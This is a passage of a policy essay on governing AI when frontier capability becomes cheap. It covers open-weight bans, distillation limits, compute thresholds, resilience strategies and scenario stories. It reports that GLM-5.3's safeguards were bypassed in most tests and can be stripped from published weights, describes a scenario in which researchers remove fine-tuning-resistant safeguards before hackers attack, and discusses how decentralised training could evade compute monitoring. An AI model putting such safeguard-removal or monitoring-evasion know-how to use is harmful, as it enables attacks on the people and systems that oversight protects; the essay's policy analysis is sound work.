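Supporters of restrictions point out that publishing a model's weights can't be undone and makes its safeguards easy to remove. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques that failed against Claude models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, adds that someone with the weights can strip the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. It compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment,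 which Congress paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. A model would be harder to remove, because companies can modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

Another objection to open weights is that they discourage investment in frontier models, which is why Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, calls them "inherently decelerationist". This worry is reasonable in the mixed case, because a leader has only a few months to earn back what it spent. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread.

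Opponents of a ban quickly organised a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can examine open models for weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It accepts that nobody can recall published weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models because they sell chips or cloud services to people who run them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with the company whose model it criticised. Just Security published a separate argument that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China.

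The evidence of harm is still thin. In Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56. Yet Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, noted in October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported in June that many AI-generated exploits found in real use weren't very good. But the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that someone broke into several South Korean banks using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These findings are compatible because they concern different models. A month is also too short to show that a model is harmless, and attackers have no reason to announce which model they used.

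A U.S. ban on Chinese models would do little about the danger that most worries its supporters, because criminals and foreign governments would keep their copies. It might reduce commercial dependence on China, since law-abiding companies would stop using the models, but that is a separate aim. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a more promising middle position. It calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce foreseeable risks as everyone else. That duty would give American developers a reason to test a model before publishing it. Requiring a license to publish could run into constitutional trouble, because *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) explains that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech.

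By autumn, Washington had moved away from a general ban. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A Senate draft went further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

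### Limits on distillation

Restricting distillation could lengthen followers' lag without limiting open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. In October 2026, Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, and separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. Zhou (2026) describes these measures in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* and notes that the US government still had no comprehensive policy on distillation at the time.

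It is unclear how long such measures would delay followers. Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, so Z.ai probably couldn't collect many of its answers, yet GLM-5.3 caught up in about five months. Z.ai could have used answers from other American models, but it also trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, which doesn't require another model's answers. Targeted limits on fraudulent accounts seem worthwhile because honest customers lose little. A general ban on distillation would prohibit a technique that the open letter's signatories, and Anthropic itself, consider legitimate.

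### Why the lag is shorter than a 2024 forecast

In March 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected developers without access to the newest chips to trail the frontier by two to three years. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that, by 2027, fully effective export controls could make training about ten times as expensive for them. It also estimated that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every eight to nine months. At that rate, better algorithms would cancel a tenfold cost penalty in

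8.5 × log₂(10) ≈ 28 months,

which is within the forecast range. In late 2026, Chinese developers were only months behind.

Both numbers now look too pessimistic for the followers. If efficiency near the frontier rises tenfold a year, a tenfold penalty takes one year to overcome. The penalty may also be smaller, because the controls have not been fully effective and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. Huawei's 2.5-fold penalty at Horinger would disappear in less than five months at that rate. This matches the observed lag partly by luck, since Chinese companies also have much smaller budgets than the American leaders. They must have made up for the smaller budgets with efficient methods, distillation or knowledge of what the leaders had achieved.

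Published weights explain why everyone else is no further behind than Moonshot and Z.ai. They don't explain how those two companies followed so quickly, except where they built on other open work. CNAS was forecasting how long restricted developers would take to *train* an equivalent model, but a hospital or a criminal group can download one. Their lag depends on how quickly the fastest follower willing to publish catches up.

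CNAS was right about the overall pattern, in which a few companies are at the frontier and capabilities spread quickly behind them. It also recommended pairing rules on compute with rules on models, including export controls on some trained models, two years before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic.

### What could end the mixed case

Closed releases would slow the spread of new capabilities but wouldn't necessarily make those capabilities expensive to reproduce. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, most people would lose the quickest way to get a new capability, but a well-funded company could still train its own version. The high-intensity case would return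 only if copying also became expensive for such companies, perhaps because they had relied on leaders' outputs or published methods that were no longer available.

Gains that grow with scale could have that effect. In the earlier example, an invention like the transformer widened a hundredfold gap in effective compute to about six hundredfold. If efficiency rose tenfold a year for both developers, that would add about nine months to the follower's lag. A series of such inventions could extend the time available for preparation from months to years.

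A breakthrough that made training cheap, or a sharp fall in the returns to extra compute, would tend to shorten the lag, possibly until there was no longer a small group of leaders whose models gave advance warning. Toner also warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 suggests how this could happen. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so anyone who had worked out the same post-training, and could afford it, could have added the new abilities to a model they already had.

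## Which combinations hold together if frontier capability becomes cheap?

If modest hardware is enough to build a frontier model, national thresholds and an international cap stop working unless governments monitor ordinary computers. Preparing for misuse still makes sense, whoever leads. Governments could also restrict research and hardware before training becomes cheap, or monitor people instead of chips, but both would take away a good deal of freedom.

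The table grades the five regimes in this low-intensity case, taking the number of leaders as given.

| Regime | One developer clearly ahead | A few developers | Many roughly level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binding rules | Conditional: its government has to leave it alone or not know about it | Fits | Fits |
| National compute thresholds | Conditional: they have to cover ordinary hardware | Conditional: they have to cover ordinary hardware | Conditional: they have to cover ordinary hardware |
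| Verified international cap | Conditional: states have to act before the method spreads | Conditional: states have to act before the method spreads | Fails without surveillance of ordinary computers |
| Control of release and access | Conditional: the method has to stay secret, as well as the weights | Conditional: every developer has to keep the method secret | Fails: outsiders can train their own models |
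| Resilience to misuse | Fits, but doesn't restrain the leader | Fits | Fits |

A world with many developers and no rules is consistent, but it could be very dangerous.

### How far a threshold would have to fall

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a government lowers its compute threshold as fast as better algorithms reduce the compute needed. The next table shows what hardware could complete a run at the threshold in six months if chips achieve 30% of their peak speed. It assumes, for illustration, that a gaming graphics card has a tenth of an H100's peak speed.

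| Threshold | Hardware needed | Years from now, tenfold annual fall | Years from now, threefold annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 21,000 H100s | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,100 H100s | 1 | 2.1 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 210 H100s | 2 | 4.2 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 21 H100s | 3 | 6.3 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2 H100s | 4 | 8.4 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2 gaming cards | 5 | 10.5 |

In the top row of the table, inspectors only have to watch large data centres. By 10²³ FLOP, a training run needs little more than the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone own without monitoring. In the bottom row, inspectors would have to watch people who own gaming computers. A sudden breakthrough could move a government from the top row to the bottom with no time to adjust.

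*The Closing Window* describes how monitoring would have to expand. Governments could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters or restrict their memory. Internet providers could look for traffic that suggests many small clusters are training one model together, and intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. Skilled adversaries might still disguise their traffic. Barnett concludes that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

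An international cap would fail sooner than a national threshold, because each state also has to convince its rivals that it is complying. A state can open its large data centres to inspectors, but it can't prove that nobody in the country is training a forbidden model at home.

### Would cheap training produce many leaders?

Pavel and colleagues expect that an unexpected breakthrough could greatly lower the resources needed for AGI and lead to rapid decentralisation. Decentralisation would happen only if other developers learned the method and had everything else they needed.

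Suppose n people know a secret training method and each has a probability p of revealing it in a given year. If they act independently, the method stays secret for the year with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that probability is 77% for a team of five, 36% for a team of 20 and 0.6% for a company where 100 people know it. Others might also discover the method for themselves. Cheap training lets a team small enough to keep a secret reach the frontier, but it also lets anyone who learns the secret use it at once.

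Even if the method spreads, few developers may have enough chips to serve many customers. Data and customer loyalty could also limit the number of competitors. In CFG's Big AI scenario, Özcan and colleagues assume that network effects in AI marketplaces strengthen the largest companies, because a marketplace becomes more useful to each user as others join.

But a group that wants to attack a power grid doesn't need customers, and it may need only a few copies of its model.

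### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should pursue resilience instead of nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Many of their proposals, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and encouragement for software companies to use AI in defence, would help whatever AI turns out to be like.

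Kapoor and Narayanan's case against nonproliferation is strongest when training is cheap. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and restrictions have to become harsher as costs fall. If a society relies on restrictions, one leak or one new method can expose everyone who neglected other defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough in cheap training could cause instability. The low-intensity case assumes that something like that breakthrough has already happened.

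Some history also supports their view. Tools that find software flaws far faster than people do have been freely available for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders had them too and knew their own systems better than attackers did. But Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

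Resilience requires money and a great deal of coordination, because many agencies and companies have to act. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little so far. They also accept that attackers don't have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's economic effects.

This slowness matters more if training is cheap. In the mixed case, defenders get some months of warning from the few leaders' models. If anyone might be first to reach a new capability, defenders may get no warning, and in the earlier software example every machine would still be exposed when the attacks began. Defences would therefore have to be general and already in place.

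Resilience works only against harm that a society can survive and repair. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of the policies they favour, including open model releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their first essay, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes too great for it to be compared with ordinary technologies. If that is right and training is already cheap, a government that wanted to change course would have little left to restrict.

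### Restricting research before training becomes cheap

Barnett wants governments to prepare while dangerous models still need large clusters, because nobody can undo the discovery of an efficient algorithm. *The Closing Window* argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably have to include limits on research, though it doesn't call for an immediate halt.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom favors discouraging research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, even if nuclear power would be slightly more expensive without it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and this method could make the enriched uranium easier to produce. A much more efficient training algorithm would remove a similar barrier to frontier AI, the need for large amounts of compute.

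Limits on hardware alone wouldn't prevent the discovery, since many past innovations took little compute. Governments would therefore have to rely heavily on restricting researchers, which is intrusive. They would have to track and interview researchers, who could still move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States would also have to show each other that they had no secret programmes, perhaps by opening classified sites.

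*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a response to Bostrom, objects that bans mostly bind people who obey them. A ban on laser enrichment would stop companies making reactor fuel but probably not North Korea. Bostrom himself points out that to persuade scientists to abandon a line of research, a government has to explain why it is dangerous, which tells others where to look.

Both objections are serious and show that restrictions would be imperfect, but even a delay of a few years could be valuable if governments used it to build defences. If they didn't, they would bear the burden of the restrictions and still be unprepared for cheap training. Restrictions on people would also matter much less once AI systems did the research.

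### Watching people instead of chips

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have removed those materials from circulation, so they would have had to stop people from using them to make bombs. They might face the same problem if gaming computers could train catastrophically dangerous models.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world greatly strengthened policing and global governance. He leaves open whether it is true. Part of the danger comes from what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million fits that description, there are about 8,000 of them worldwide.

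Persuading half of them to change their minds would help little. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere across k orders of magnitude, halving the group removes about 0.3/k of the risk, because log₁₀(2) is about 0.3. That is 10% if k is 3 and 5% if k is 6, the same range that Bostrom suggests.

Bostrom therefore considers a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems would examine the recordings and alert officers to suspicious activity. The system would cost $140 per person a year, or more than $1 trillion in total, which he puts at less than 1% of world output. Every country would need something similar, because a single country without it could be enough for a catastrophe.

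The best argument for building such a system early is that nobody could build one in the days or weeks after a dangerous discovery. Bostrom suggests that governments might develop the capacity and leave most of it unused. But he acknowledges that even a standby system makes oppression more likely, and he offers no overall judgement on whether the protection would be worth it.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. It would have to suppress opposition to stay in power, and many of the deadliest events in history were states killing their own people. The essay instead proposes speeding up technology in general, so that protective inventions such as better vaccines arrive sooner. This depends on every danger having an antidote, a claim the essay bases mainly on the large number of beneficial inventions. It also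 depends on people using the antidotes. Faster research wouldn't necessarily make hospitals update their computers or governments stockpile protective equipment faster.

Cheap training alone doesn't create the situation Bostrom describes, because a model isn't a weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials without recording everyone's life, and Bostrom supports targeted measures of this kind. Universal surveillance would become a serious option only if individuals could use a cheap model to cause mass destruction with things they already have and no defence worked.

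### The case for spreading power

Some people would welcome cheap training. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that if one organisation controlled AGI, it could permanently impose values that much of the world rejects. Competition for control of the organisation might also favour its most ruthless members. *AI Pathways* includes a more hopeful scenario built on "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic, defensive and differential acceleration. In this scenario, people coordinate from the bottom up and build defences into technology from the start.

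Others are trying to make decentralised training practical. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) divide a model into blocks that different computers train separately, each with its own objective, so a computer needs memory for only one block. On a small text-prediction test, the assembled model had a loss of 1.359, against about 1.32 for a comparable model trained as a whole. In simulations of an ordinary internet connection, the method worked as well as synchronised training when 86% of the updates arrived in time, but noticeably worse when only 22% did.

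These are small experiments by the company developing the method, and they don't show that it would work for training a frontier model. The method reduces the memory needed on each computer but not the total number of operations. If it worked at scale, it could help people avoid limits on cluster size or memory.

Spreading the ability to train models would not spread power equally, because whoever owns the most chips could still run the most copies. Defending a society also requires many well-intentioned developers to cooperate, while a single hostile one may be enough to harm it. The case for decentralisation is strongest if defence has the advantage and the main danger is abuse by a government or company, and weakest if a few people could cause irreversible harm.

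### Two stories about decentralised AI

CFG's Decentralised Mayhem shows how badly open access could go, but it isn't really about cheap training. Özcan and colleagues' scenario begins in 2027, when a company called FrontierAI uses five times as much compute as anyone has used for a public model and produces a much more reliable agent. Rivals hire FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods, and four months later OmniAI publishes the weights of a similar model.

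OmniAI adds safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning and holds back the software that turns the model into an agent. Volunteers soon write their own agent software, and by December a research group has removed the safeguards without making the model less capable. Hackers then attack retailers, transport networks and local governments. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China ban open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

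The ban can't recall the weights, and better algorithms would soon let developers avoid it. The largest public models in the scenario already use more than 10²⁷ FLOP, so FrontierAI's run takes at least 5 × 10²⁷. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, an equally capable model would take less than 10²⁶ FLOP after about 1.7 years, and anyone could legally publish one by early 2029.

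In this mixed case, the outcome depends on leaked methods, a company willing to publish, removable safeguards and organisations that ignore OmniAI's warnings. In the alternative ending, A Bright Winter, FrontierAI's run disappoints. Open models are still widely available, but large companies and essential services have strengthened their defences, and society copes. Decentralisation alone therefore doesn't explain the mayhem. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* similarly concludes that open-weight models can prevent power from becoming concentrated but need strong defences against misuse.

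RAND's The Wild Frontier is closer to the low-intensity case. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is cheap and easy to build and run, and that governments can't control chips or finished models. In this scenario, companies, criminals and political radicals use AGI for their own purposes, some developers neglect safety, and governments exhaust their resources dealing with several crises at once.

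In The Wild Frontier, cheap AGI explains why so many groups have it, but not why governments lose. Companies also deploy AGI widely in RAND's Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, but there it makes society more resilient because people can defend themselves cheaply against cyberattacks. The outcomes differ largely because the coalition scenario assumes that defence keeps pace with attack and that developers can make AGI reliable, while The Wild Frontier assumes neither. If both assumptions held, governments might cope much better even if AGI were just as cheap.

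Pavel and colleagues compare The Wild Frontier to American fears in the 1960s that many countries would soon have nuclear weapons. Bostrom counts only nine states that have them today, partly because of treaties and partly because the material is hard to make. Cheap AGI would have no such physical barrier, so the comparison describes the fear better than it predicts how widely AGI would spread.

### One hidden leader or many visible ones

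A single developer with a secret training method that uses little compute is the hardest kind to find, because it doesn't need an enormous data centre and may have told nobody what its model can do. *The Closing Window* warns that without better information, someone could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

Authorities would have to track people and money more than the size of training runs. Barnett suggests interviews, inspectors based permanently at AI companies and protection for whistleblowers. These measures suit a known company that is hiding a discovery, but authorities couldn't place an inspector in a group they didn't know about. A government running a secret programme might reveal it by recruiting top researchers, since relatively few people can advance the frontier. A small group might be noticed only when it rented many chips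 to run copies of its model, so cloud companies' customer records could remain useful after training thresholds had stopped working.

If the government found the leader and published its method, the leader would lose its monopoly, but there could then be hundreds of dangerous developers instead of one. Whistleblowers would therefore need a secure way to report to a regulator, and the regulator would need to protect the method as carefully as the developer does. The regulator would also need independent oversight, or the monopoly might pass to the government.

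When there are many visible developers, the method can no longer be kept secret and inspecting everyone is impractical. Rules on harmful uses and dangerous materials, combined with stronger defences, are better suited to this situation. Legal liability could also encourage developers to take care, although Narayanan and Kapoor note that the cause of a harm is often hard to prove and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful work. Liability also does little to deter someone who has no assets or doesn't expect to survive.
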